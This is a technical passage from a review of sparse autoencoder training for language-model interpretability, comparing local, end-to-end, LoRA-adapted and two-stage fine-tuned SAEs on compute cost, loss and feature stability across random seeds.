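With dictionaries as wide as those of 2024, the count would give between 1.9 and 2.8 for all three models, similar to GPT-2 small. The narrower dictionary can explain most of the rise for GPT-2 Large. For the other two models, the count is far too low, so something else must also be slowing e2e training or speeding up local training. One possible cause is Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, because the count leaves out the KL loss, which takes more compute as the vocabulary grows. That wouldn't explain Pythia-1B, whose vocabulary is about the same size as GPT-2's.

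Halving the samples and also cutting the dictionary ratio to 20 would leave 37% of the e2e operations and shorten the layer 6 run to roughly four and a half hours. The overhead ratio would be 3.4, the same as with the smaller dictionary alone.

It is harder to say whether the performance losses would also add up, because each 2024 sweep changed one setting and held the other fixed. Early work on local SAEs is mildly encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that larger dictionaries took longer to converge in its experiments, which used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and one to three passes over them. If that also holds for e2e training, an SAE with a smaller dictionary would need fewer samples to reach its best performance, and cutting both together would hurt performance less than the separate sweeps suggest.

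## Time to reach a given loss, and adapting the model instead

An overhead ratio compares two runs on the same number of tokens. Someone who needs an SAE that keeps the language model's loss below a given level will care more about how many hours each method takes to reach that level. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on two models. Local training reached only one of the losses they list, and end-to-end training reached it sooner. Training the SAE locally, freezing it, and then adapting the language model to it was usually faster than both.

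### The experiment

Chen and colleagues trained local and e2e TopK SAEs, all with K = 64, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. The local and e2e SAEs therefore had the same number of active features on every token, and any difference in cross-entropy loss came from the training. They trained the e2e SAEs on KL divergence alone, without the downstream terms.

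The dictionaries had 18,432 features on Gemma and 16,384 on Llama, an expansion factor of 8 in both cases. Training used 2 billion tokens for Gemma and 4 billion for Llama, about five and ten times the 2024 budget.

For the third method, Chen and colleagues saved a copy of the local SAE after every tenth of its training. They inserted each copy into the model, froze the copy, and trained small adapters in the model's own layers for another 15 million tokens on Gemma or 100 million on Llama. This shows the loss reached by stopping local training at each point and adapting the model from there.

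### LoRA adapters

The adapters use low-rank adaptation, a method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced for fine-tuning large models cheaply. A frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns gets a trainable addition:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx .$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, so the adapter has only $r(d+k)$ weights. For a square matrix as wide as Gemma-2-2B's residual stream (2,304), a rank of 64 means training about 295,000 weights instead of 5.3 million. Chen and colleagues used this rank in the timing experiments and put adapters in the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer.

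Training chooses the adapter weights $\Theta$ to minimise

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y),$$

where $y$ is the original model's prediction and $\hat y$ is the adapted model's prediction with the SAE inserted. This is the KL term from the e2e loss, but with a different part of the system free to move. E2e training changes the SAE to suit the model, while LoRA changes the model to suit the SAE. A step of either kind needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the model, so adaptation costs about as much per token as e2e training. It saves time by needing far fewer tokens.

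Where the adapters can go depends on the SAE. A TopK SAE keeps 64 features whatever vector it receives, so adapters in earlier layers can't change its sparsity. They can change the sparsity of a JumpReLU SAE, the type proposed in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which has a learned threshold $\theta$ for each feature and applies

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta).$$

The step function $H$ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the number of active features varies with the input. Adapters placed before the SAE could push more features over their thresholds, which would improve the reconstruction and lower the KL divergence but make the feature activations less sparse.

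Adding an L0 penalty to the adapters' loss wouldn't easily prevent this, because the workaround in *Jumping Ahead* for L0's missing gradient applies only to the thresholds, which are frozen here. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE, since those layers don't affect its input.

### Hours to each loss

The original Gemma-2-2B has a loss of 2.476 with no SAE inserted. The speedup in the last column is the e2e time divided by the time for local training plus LoRA. A dash means the method never reached that loss.

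| Loss, Gemma-2-2B | Local + LoRA | Local | e2e | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 12h | 59h | 37h | 3.1 |
| 2.59 | 12h | – | 79h | 6.5 |
| 2.58 | 12h | – | 148h | 12.2 |
| 2.57 | 12h | – | 243h | 20.0 |
| 2.57 down to 2.55 | 12h–107h | – | – | – |

The e2e SAE reached a loss of 2.60 in 37 hours, 22 hours before the local SAE, which never reached 2.59. The next three improvements of 0.01 took the e2e SAE 42, 69 and 95 hours.

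LoRA's time is 12 hours in four rows because the earliest SAE that Chen and colleagues adapted, saved a tenth of the way through local training, already had a loss of 2.57 after adaptation. An SAE saved earlier might have reached 2.60 sooner, so the speedup of 3.1 may be too low.

Llama-3.2-1B has a loss of 2.548 without an SAE, and LoRA's advantage there was smaller.

| Loss, Llama-3.2-1B | Local + LoRA | Local | e2e | Speedup |
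|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.73 | 9h | – | 96h | 10.4 |
| 2.72 | 12h | – | 113h | 9.1 |
| 2.71 | 19h | – | 135h | 7.1 |
| 2.70 | 70h | – | 156h | 2.2 |
| 2.70 down to 2.67 | – | – | 156h–213h | – |

On Llama, LoRA's speedup over e2e training shrinks from about 10 times to about 2 times as the target loss gets lower. Going from 2.71 to 2.70 took LoRA another 51 hours because it needed a local SAE that had trained for much longer, and only e2e training reached losses below 2.70. E2e training was therefore worth the time for someone who wants the lowest possible loss, but it took nine times as long as LoRA to reach 2.72.

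It isn't clear why the two models differ. The Llama SAEs trained on twice as many tokens as the Gemma SAEs, which gave e2e training more time to gain an advantage, but the Llama adapters also trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as the Gemma adapters. Each model had only one SAE of each kind, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

### Slower per token, faster to a target

The time to reach a target is the number of tokens needed multiplied by the time per token. E2e training has a higher time per token by a factor of $R$, the overhead ratio. It still gets there first if

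$$\frac{n_{\text{local}}}{n_{\text{e2e}}} > R,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens each method needs.

E2e training can need far fewer tokens because it doesn't spend them on learning to copy directions that hardly affect the predictions.

We can estimate both sides of the inequality from the Gemma table. The 12-hour LoRA result is a tenth of the local run plus the adaptation. If the 107-hour result is the whole local run plus the same adaptation, then the remaining nine tenths of the run took 95 hours. The whole run would have taken about 105 hours, and the adaptation one to two hours.

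The same reasoning can be checked on Llama. The 12-hour and 70-hour results imply that the local run took 64 hours and the adaptation about 6. The SAE saved a fifth of the way through the local run should then be ready at 19 hours, which matches the table.

The Gemma e2e run took at least 243 hours, and its plot ends at around 300 hours, so e2e training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as local training on the same number of tokens. But the e2e SAE needed only 250 to 300 million tokens to reach a loss of 2.60, roughly a quarter of the 1.1 billion or so that the local SAE needed. E2e training therefore reached that loss sooner, because the saving in tokens more than made up for the extra time per token.

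That result depends on how efficient the local training was. Kaneko and colleagues measured an overhead ratio of 6.1 on the same model. At that ratio, the local SAE would have reached 2.60 first, even though it needed four times as many tokens.

The ratio may be lower because the local run on Gemma went through the whole model instead of stopping at layer 12. The basic operation count gives a ratio of 2.1 in that case, compared with 4.9 if the run stops early. However, the estimated ratio on Llama is 3.3, which is too high for a local run through the whole model. For Llama, the count gives about 1.6 without early stopping and 2.4 with it.

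Local training takes less time per token, but this matters much less for the harder targets because the loss nearly stops falling. The local SAE on Gemma improved by less than 0.01 over roughly the last 46 hours of its run, and the one on Llama never reached even the easiest target in the table. Braun and colleagues (2024) similarly found that extra training samples stopped improving local SAEs on GPT-2 small.

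The dashes apply only to K = 64. A local SAE with a larger K would reach a lower loss in about the same number of hours, but there would be more active features to examine on each token.

### The saving in backward passes

Chen and colleagues also counted backward passes through the language model. Based on the token budgets, their method used 130 times fewer than e2e training on Gemma (15 million tokens instead of 2 billion) and 40 times fewer on Llama (100 million instead of 4 billion). Local training doesn't affect the count because it requires no backward passes through the language model.

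The saving in hours is much smaller because local training takes up most of the time, about ten and a half of the 12 hours in the first Gemma result. Adapting the fully trained SAE brings the total to 107 hours, still less than half the length of the e2e run.

The counts also include the full e2e training run, although it reached the easier targets well before the end. When it reached a loss of 2.60 on Gemma, it had made only 16 to 20 times as many backward passes as the adaptation did.

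### Changing the model under study

The main objection to LoRA is that it changes the network the SAE is supposed to explain. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* points out that many interpretability researchers would rather analyse the original model.

Chen and colleagues argue that an SAE is a poor guide to the original model anyway. The model performs significantly worse when it has only the SAE's features, so it must use information that the features leave out. Adapting the model makes it rely more on the features that people can interpret, so researchers can be more confident that they understand what the adapted model is doing.

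This is a good argument for anyone willing to study or deploy the modified model with the SAE in place. With the SAE inserted, adaptation improved the model's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which are standard tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. This suggests that using the modified model could be practical. Chen and colleagues also adapted one model to several SAEs at once.

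The argument is much weaker for someone who wants to know why the original model produced a particular answer. The KL objective trains the adapted model to match the original's predictions, but the adapted layers may compute them differently. E2e SAEs raise the same worry, but they leave the layers that use the features unchanged.

Adapters in the layers before the SAE cause a further problem because they change the activations it receives. TopK fixes how many features are active but not which ones, so a feature could respond to different text in the adapted model than in the original.

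Adapting only the layers after the SAE avoids this. The SAE then receives the original activations, so every feature is active exactly where it was before. Chen and colleagues tested this version on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They trained the adapters on 15 million tokens of the Pile, a large text dataset, and evaluated them on another million.

Across different sparsities, dictionary sizes and layers, adaptation removed between 30% and 55% of the increase in cross-entropy loss. The remaining increase was between 0.01 and 0.17. Higher-rank adapters consistently gave lower losses, and the adapters were still improving when training ended. The method also worked better on larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, and with sparser SAEs. Chen and colleagues note that the loss increase may have been larger to begin with in these cases.

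Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE gave much of the benefit of adapting every layer, so a researcher could leave most of the original model unchanged. The improvement was concentrated on tokens that the model already predicted well with the SAE inserted, which suggests that adaptation helps less on tokens where the SAE loses the most information.

### Adapting the SAE or the model

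If a short period of KL training is enough, it could be used to fine-tune the SAE instead of the model. Karvonen compared the two options in 2025, using a local TopK SAE with K = 80 and about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One run fine-tuned the SAE on output and reconstruction error, while the others froze it and trained LoRA adapters, either throughout the model or only after the SAE. All runs used 25 million tokens and a learning rate that fell from 0.00005 to zero.

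Fine-tuning the SAE gave a slightly lower loss than adapting the whole model, and a clearly lower loss than adapting only the later layers. It was also slightly faster than LoRA, probably because the gradient can stop at the SAE, whereas training adapters in the early layers requires backpropagating through the rest of the model.

The narrow win over whole-model LoRA isn't strong evidence that fine-tuning the SAE is better. Karvonen's adapters had rank 16, while those in the timing experiments had rank 64, and Chen and colleagues found that higher ranks reliably lowered the loss. The comparison also covers only one SAE, and the adapters might have done better with a different learning rate. Fine-tuning the SAE beat the adapters placed after the SAE by a larger margin, so a higher rank is less likely to close that gap.

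Even if the two methods performed equally well, fine-tuning the SAE would be better for most purposes, since it leaves the original model intact and works with any type of SAE. Karvonen also found that combining the methods gave little extra improvement, which suggests that they correct mostly the same error.

Adapters placed after the SAE are still useful when the SAE has to stay the same. Fine-tuning the SAE changes its features, so a researcher who has labelled thousands of them would have to check whether the labels still fit. Adapters in the later layers keep the labels valid, but the loss is higher than with fine-tuning and part of the model has changed.

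## Starting from a locally trained autoencoder, 2025

Braun and colleagues suggested in 2024 that end-to-end training could start from a local SAE. They had found that the features of e2e+downstream SAEs partly matched those of local SAEs, so an SAE that starts from a local one should have less left to learn. The match was much weaker for plain e2e SAEs, so the argument is weaker for them.

A forum commenter asked them how close a local SAE would come to an e2e+downstream SAE with increasing amounts of extra training on KL divergence or downstream error. They didn't run the experiment, but replied that training speed hadn't been their focus and that they expected big gains from mixing local and end-to-end training.

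Adam Karvonen tried a version of this in March 2025, in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. His method trains the SAE locally for most of the run, then through the language model for the last 25 million tokens, or 0.5% to 10% of a typical budget. This final stage removed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy loss increase that local SAEs cause. In most comparisons, the result was at least as good as training end to end from the beginning.

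### Balancing the two errors

The first stage is local training on MSE, as usual. The second stage uses end-to-end steps and measures two errors: the MSE at the SAE's own layer and the KL divergence at the output. The loss combines them:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}} .$$

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. Training recomputes α on every batch, so the two terms are always the same size. If a batch has an MSE of 200 and a KL divergence of 0.4, then α is 500, both terms are 200, and the loss is 200.

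Some scaling of this kind is necessary because the two errors can differ greatly in size, by a factor of 50 to 1,000 in Karvonen's experiments, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. Adding them without a weight would leave the KL divergence with almost no influence. Braun and colleagues had set the weight in their e2e+downstream loss by hand.

The scaling also keeps the total equal to the MSE, so any other term in the loss, such as a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty, keeps the weight that the experimenter chose during local training. However, the total no longer shows whether the KL divergence is falling, so the divergence has to be logged separately.

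For this to work, the gradient calculation must treat α as a constant. Otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out, since α times KL is just the MSE again, and the second stage would be more local training. With α held constant, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{MSE}\,\big(\nabla \log \mathrm{MSE} + \nabla \log \mathrm{KL}\big).$$

A change to the SAE that lowers the KL divergence by 1% therefore counts as much as one that lowers the MSE by 1%. At the start of fine-tuning, local training has already nearly minimized the MSE, so the MSE gradient is small and most of the total gradient comes from the KL term. The MSE term matters more later, when it limits how far the SAE's output can drift from its input.

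α fluctuates a little from batch to batch. Karvonen considered averaging it over several batches but preferred an exact balance on each one, and found that this did not harm the final loss.

For ReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty should in theory carry over perfectly, but L0 drifted somewhat, perhaps because the fine-tuning texts were not shuffled. Karvonen corrected this by adjusting the penalty by 0.1% after a step, up if L0 was too high and down if it was too low. TopK SAEs don't need this adjustment.

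Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The main text describes the mixture as more effective, but the experiment found virtually no difference in validation loss. However, MSE became significantly worse without its own term. The MSE term is therefore worth including to keep the SAE's output close to the real activations, rather than to improve the model's predictions.

The learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls linearly to zero over the 25 million tokens. Karvonen found this decay important for the best results.

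### The 500-million-token comparison

To compare the method with full end-to-end training, Karvonen trained two groups of TopK SAEs on the same 500 million tokens of text, in the same order. One group used the KL+MSE loss throughout. The other used MSE alone for the first 475 million tokens and KL+MSE for the last 25 million.

| Model | Dictionary | K | Loss after fine-tuning, compared with full end-to-end training |
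|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 16,000 | 80 | Slightly better |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 20 | Worse |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 40 | Equal or better |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 80 | Equal or better |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 160 | Equal or better |

The two-stage runs took about half as long.

The exception at K = 20 is important because end-to-end training is largely meant to provide very sparse descriptions. Karvonen's fine-tuned SAE with K = 20 had not finished converging, so more tokens or a different learning rate might close the gap. The choice of features may also matter more when an SAE can use only 20 of them, and a short stage at a low learning rate may be able to adjust features but not replace many of them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

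At K = 160, local training did about as well as full end-to-end training, or slightly better, but fine-tuning still improved on local training alone. Karvonen suggests that MSE is an easier objective and may be good enough when many features are available.

The last stage in this comparison used 25 million tokens, a small share of the data, but it updated the SAE about 24,400 times because each update used a single text of 1,024 tokens. That is nearly as many updates as in a full run of the 2024 experiments, which used much larger batches. Fine-tuning with much larger batches would give far fewer updates from the same 25 million tokens and might need a higher learning rate or more data.

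### The cost of a two-stage run

Suppose that local training on all the tokens takes one unit of time and that an end-to-end step takes $r$ times as long as a local one. If the last 5% of the tokens use end-to-end steps, the run takes

$$T = 0.95 + 0.05\,r .$$

Full end-to-end training takes $r$, so the proportion of time saved is

$$1 - \frac{0.95 + 0.05\,r}{r} = 0.95\left(1 - \frac1r\right).$$

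The table applies the formula to the ratio of about 2.1 implied by Karvonen's 50% saving and to ratios from other experiments, including those timed by Kaneko and colleagues. Only the saving in the first row was measured.

| Experiment | Overhead ratio $r$ | Two-stage time, relative to local | Time saved, relative to e2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's runs | 2.1 | 1.06 | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 (2024) | 2.4 | 1.07 | 55% |
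| GPT-2 Large (2026) | 4.0 | 1.15 | 71% |
| Pythia-1B (2026) | 5.2 | 1.21 | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B (2026) | 6.1 | 1.25 | 79% |

A two-stage run on Gemma-2-2B would take about 10.3 hours, compared with the 50.0 hours Kaneko and colleagues measured for end-to-end training. The method saves the most where the overhead ratio is highest.

The saving can't exceed 95%, however large $r$ becomes, because 5% of the end-to-end run remains. Karvonen expects savings of more than 90% in some situations, which with a 5% final stage would require an overhead ratio above 19, far higher than any of these measurements. A larger token budget lowers the required ratio if the final stage stays at 25 million tokens. With a total of 5 billion tokens, that stage is only 0.5% of training, and a ratio of about 10.5 is enough.

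The token budget also determines how much time fine-tuning adds, relative to local training alone. Fine-tuning on a fraction $f$ of the tokens adds $f(r-1)$ times the duration of a fully local run. At $r = 6$, it adds 50% to a run of 250 million tokens but only 2.5% to a run of 5 billion. Both figures assume that 25 million tokens is the right amount of fine-tuning. Karvonen's comparison of the two methods used a single budget of 500 million tokens, so it doesn't show how the best amount of fine-tuning changes with the budget or the size of the model.

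Someone who downloads a finished local SAE only has to run the last stage. At the speed of Chen and colleagues' end-to-end run on Gemma-2-2B, training on 25 million tokens would take three to four hours. Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs this way, using 15 million tokens for each. The SAEs came from SAEBench, a public suite of SAE tests that includes a collection of trained SAEs.

### Evidence for one easily corrected error

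This small amount of training has a surprisingly large effect. Karvonen attributes this to local training finding good features but leaving an error that is simple to correct, and that several methods correct. The evidence comes from experiments on a single SAE, the one Karvonen also used for the comparison with LoRA.

One of them used low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning of the SAE's weights. A rank-2 adapter achieved more than half of the improvement. The SAE's encoder and decoder together have about 302 million weights, while rank-2 adapters on both matrices would have about 271,000.

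More than half of the improvement must come from a correction that many features share, because a rank-2 adapter cannot correct thousands of features independently. On the decoder, it can move each feature's direction only within a single plane common to all 65,000 features. On the encoder, it can adjust each feature's strength using only two measurements of the activation vector.

Another experiment left the SAE alone and added a small layer after it. If $\hat a$ is the SAE's output, the new output is

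$$\hat a + UV\hat a ,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are low-rank matrices. $V$ starts at zero, so the layer changes nothing until training begins. This achieved roughly 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE, and so did a small neural network in the same position.

The linear version is really a restricted way of training the decoder. Since $\hat a = D^\top z + b_d$, the new output is

$$(I + UV)D^\top z + (I+UV)b_d ,$$

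which is the output of an SAE with a different dictionary and a different bias. The feature strengths $z$ stay exactly the same. Much of the improvement is therefore available without changing when any feature activates, so existing labels would stay valid.

After local training, the decoder is already close to the best one for MSE, so a further linear correction to the output can't reduce the MSE by much. The correction must instead improve the model's predictions by accepting more error in directions that hardly affect them and reducing the error in directions that affect them more.

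Karvonen also argues that the improvements are not additive. After fine-tuning the SAE, adding either the linear layer or the small network gave little further benefit. If the methods corrected separate errors, each addition should have helped about as much as it did without fine-tuning.

This is weak evidence for the linear layer, because full fine-tuning has already trained the decoder on the same loss, and the linear layer can't do anything that a different decoder couldn't. If the fine-tuning had converged, the layer was bound to add little. The small network is a better test because it can make nonlinear corrections. LoRA adapters in the language model are an even better test because they can change how later layers use the SAE's output. Combining them with fine-tuning also added little.

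The case for a shared error is therefore reasonable, at least for this SAE. But the easily corrected error is only part of the total, since fine-tuning removes 20% to 50% of the loss increase and leaves at least half. The rest may come from information that K features can't represent, which adjusting the decoder won't recover.

A partial reduction could still help circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how features combine to produce a particular output. The part the SAE fails to reconstruct goes into an "error node", which is often among the largest contributors to the output. Karvonen expects fine-tuning to make the SAE's errors less important to the output, but did not test this on circuits.

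### How strong the end-to-end baseline was

Whether fine-tuning matches end-to-end training depends on how good the end-to-end SAEs were. There are several reasons to think Karvonen's could have been better.

Karvonen describes training with KL+MSE throughout as the method of Braun and colleagues, but their 2024 SAEs used different losses. The plain e2e SAEs had no MSE term, and the e2e+downstream SAEs had one only for later layers. For all 500 million tokens, Karvonen's loss gives error at the SAE's own layer the same proportional weight as error at the output. This makes it harder for the SAE to drop information that later layers don't use, which removes part of the advantage of training end to end.

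The learning rate was probably not ideal either. All of these SAEs trained at 0.00005, and Karvonen did not tune the rate separately for end-to-end training, reasoning that the scaled loss has the same size as the MSE. That makes reusing the rate reasonable but not necessarily optimal, because the KL divergence can have a very different gradient from the MSE even when the two terms are equal. The peak rate in the 2024 experiments was ten times as high, although a direct comparison is difficult because each update there used 16 texts.

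The full end-to-end runs also kept their learning rate constant, even though Karvonen found decay important for fine-tuning. In the description of the method, the rate falls to zero in the last stage, but the settings for the 500-million-token comparison list a constant rate. If the fine-tuned SAEs got the decay, some of their advantage could come from that rather than from the order of the two stages. Decaying the rate over the last 25 million tokens of the end-to-end runs as well would settle the question.

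Each batch came from a single text, and this lack of variety probably hurt both groups. The balance between KL and MSE also depended on that one text. Karvonen omitted the usual shuffling from the local stage to match the end-to-end runs, so the comparison may understate the quality of both two-stage and end-to-end SAEs.

The result at K = 160 is the clearest sign of a weak baseline. Local training did as well as end-to-end training there, although an SAE trained on the model's output should preserve that output better than one trained without it. By contrast, end-to-end training had a clear advantage in both the 2024 experiments and those by Chen and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B itself.

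Chen and colleagues also trained their SAEs on four times as many tokens, and 500 million may be too few for an e2e SAE to show its full advantage. But Karvonen's comparison gave both methods the same number of tokens, not the same training time. A two-stage run could have used about twice as many tokens in the time the end-to-end run took.

Karvonen's results are good evidence that fine-tuning gives most of the benefit of an untuned end-to-end run at much lower cost, but weaker evidence that it can match the best end-to-end SAE someone could train. The first point matters more for most users, since few can afford to tune full end-to-end runs on a large model.

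### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) soon used the method in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public release of SAEs for five of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained the SAEs on MSE, then fine-tuned "a select few" through the language model.

Their loss adds a setting, β, to control the balance:

$$L = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta} .$$

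α is again MSE divided by KL, and they state explicitly that it counts as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β to 1 gives Karvonen's loss, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary local training. With β at 3, a 1% reduction in KL divergence would count as much as a 3% reduction in MSE. Because α removes the difference in scale, the same β should mean the same thing at every layer, dictionary size and level of sparsity. This matters when one team has to train hundreds of SAEs and can't tune each of them.

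These are JumpReLU SAEs, so the number of active features (L0) can change during fine-tuning. The local stage penalized the squared distance between L0 and a target value. If the same penalty is kept during fine-tuning, it would push L0 back if it drifts in either direction, as Karvonen's rule does for ReLU SAEs.

McDougall and colleagues don't report the value of β they used or give separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs. The release therefore shows that an experienced team considered the method worth using on some SAEs, but it provides no new evidence of how well the method works.

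The size of the release may explain why they fine-tuned only a few SAEs. For every layer of every model, they trained SAEs at three places, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, which makes 12 SAEs per layer. Local SAEs at the same place can share activations, but fine-tuning needs separate passes through the later layers for each SAE, and these take a lot of compute in a model with 27 billion parameters. Even if fine-tuning adds little compute for one SAE, it can add a great deal across the whole collection.

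Elsewhere in the release, they made SAEs for the chat versions of the models by continuing to train the base versions' SAEs on chat conversations, without any end-to-end training. They report that starting from the base SAEs made training converge faster and kept the sparsity more stable. This supports the more general idea behind the 2024 proposal, that an SAE trained for one purpose can be a useful starting point for training another.

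### Tuning only the decoder

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar last stage for a different reason. For each token, its SAE reads the layer whose activations most influence the model's prediction, according to the gradient, rather than one fixed layer. Inserting this SAE into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with K = 64 lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.20, which means the model predicted the next token better with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction than with its own activations.

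They suspected that the decoder had learned to emphasise directions that help with prediction. To test this, they took an SAE trained on about 100 million tokens, froze its encoder, and tuned the decoder on about 20 million more. The loss was MSE plus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and the learning rate was 0.00005, a tenth of the original rate.

| | KL divergence | Change in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
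| Before tuning | 495 | −0.20 |
| After tuning | 98 | +0.07 |
| Ordinary local TopK SAE, for comparison | 109 | +0.10 |

The KL divergences look large because the code seems to sum them over each 512-token text. Per token, they would be about 0.97 before tuning and 0.19 after.

Tuning the decoder removed 80% of the KL divergence, although the features activated exactly as before. This agrees with Karvonen's finding that a simple change to the SAE's output can correct much of the error. But this case is less typical because the SAE started much further from the model's original predictions than an ordinary local TopK SAE does. After tuning, it was only slightly closer to them than the ordinary one.

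The improvement in next-token prediction disappeared at the same time. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the directions the decoder had learned. The result fits that explanation, but training on KL divergence would have pushed towards the same outcome whatever the cause, because it penalises any departure from the original model, including one that improves the predictions.

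This SAE's cross-entropy loss got worse while the SAE became more faithful to the model. In most experiments on end-to-end training, cross-entropy loss and KL divergence improve together, so either can be used to test quality. But when an SAE improves on the model's predictions, only the KL divergence measures how far it is from reproducing them.

The test also shows why automatic scaling is useful. Before tuning, the SAE's MSE, normalised as in Zeng and colleagues' work, was 0.24. If the KL divergence in the loss was on the same scale as in their results, 0.1 times that divergence was about 50, some 200 times the MSE, so the tuning in effect optimised KL divergence alone. Karvonen's scaling factor, α, would have made the two terms equal.

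Zeng and colleagues were not trying to save time, and they did not compare the tuned SAE with one trained end to end from the start. Their final stage used a sixth of all the tokens, while Karvonen's used a twentieth. By the same cost formula, with an overhead ratio of 6, a final stage of that length would save about 69% of the time a full end-to-end run takes, compared with 79% for Karvonen's.

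## Whether shorter training finds the same features

The fine-tuned SAEs in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* mostly matched full end-to-end training on cross-entropy loss, so they are a good substitute when the language model only needs to keep working with an SAE inserted. However, most researchers want to interpret the features, and two SAEs can reach the same loss with very different features.

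### Features that depend on the random seed

Braun and colleagues found a clear case of this in 2024, when they retrained each type of SAE with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training texts. For each feature at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they used cosine similarity to find the most similar dictionary direction in the SAE trained with the other seed. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

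Local SAEs learned similar features with either seed, and so did e2e+downstream SAEs. Plain e2e SAEs learned quite different features with each seed. L0 and loss barely depended on the seed for any of the three types, so the usual measures of quality did not reflect this difference.

This is probably because KL divergence constrains only the model's output. Many different vectors at layer 6 lead to the same predictions, and the seed affects which of them the SAE learns to produce. The downstream terms rule out many of these vectors.

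A dictionary direction determines a feature's effect on the model but not when the feature activates, so two e2e features could point in different directions and still activate on the same text. A reader of the paper later checked this and found that the tokens that activate plain e2e SAE features also overlapped much less across seeds.

Local features aren't always stable either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a stricter test on local TopK SAEs. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by dictionary direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42% of their features.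 SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Earlier work on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, and in their own tests ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. The 2024 results may therefore not apply to TopK SAEs, which Chen and colleagues and Karvonen used for their end-to-end runs.

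Dictionary size also affects how many features recur across seeds. In one family of SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match across seeds fell from 92% with 512 features to 55% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many features active. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with larger dictionaries, and more overlap with longer training. Using a smaller dictionary and shortening the run both save time, but the first should make features easier to reproduce and the second should make them harder.

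Some of this instability may be harmless. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the unstable features carry little information about the activations or the predictions, and lie in subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs might therefore describe the same small region of activation space with different axes. This makes the instability less worrying for the SAE as a whole, but it is still a problem for claims based on a single feature.

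### What a local start leaves out

The case for starting from a local SAE rests on the partial match that Braun and colleagues found between e2e+downstream and local features. The e2e+downstream features fell into two groups, one close to local features and the other very different.

Starting from a locally trained sparse autoencoder suits the end-to-end features that closely resemble local ones, because those are already nearly learned. A brief final stage of end-to-end training would probably miss most of the features that have no close local counterpart.

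The local SAE also has features that the e2e+downstream SAE lacks. Braun and colleagues plotted the features of both SAEs on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together, then examined the areas where most features came from one SAE.

| Area of the map | e2e+downstream features | Local features |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, the boundary between two texts | 48 | 2 |
| Layer 6, positions late in a text | 18 | 91 |
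| Layer 6, words that open a new idea, such as "However" | 3 | 67 |
| Layer 10, directions pointing away from the first principal component | 2 | 593 |

These counts exaggerate some of the differences. A neighbouring area at layer 6 contained similar features for opening words, 19 from the e2e+downstream SAE and 8 from the local SAE. But local SAEs seemed to divide concepts more finely. One had separate features for "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the e2e+downstream SAE had features for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Local features were also more similar to their nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with cosine similarity 0.04 higher than for e2e+downstream features and 0.17 higher than for plain e2e features.

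The 593 features at layer 10 pose the biggest problem for starting from a locally trained SAE. They relate to the direction that hardly affects GPT-2 small's predictions except at the first position. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone would do little to preserve these features, so training could repurpose them. Karvonen's loss also includes the reconstruction error, which still penalizes the SAE for failing to reconstruct that direction.

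Starting from a locally trained SAE might reduce plain e2e training's sensitivity to the random seed. Two people who fine-tune the same public SAE should end up with much the same features, because neither run moves far from that SAE. But their agreement would come from the shared starting point, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model uses those features.

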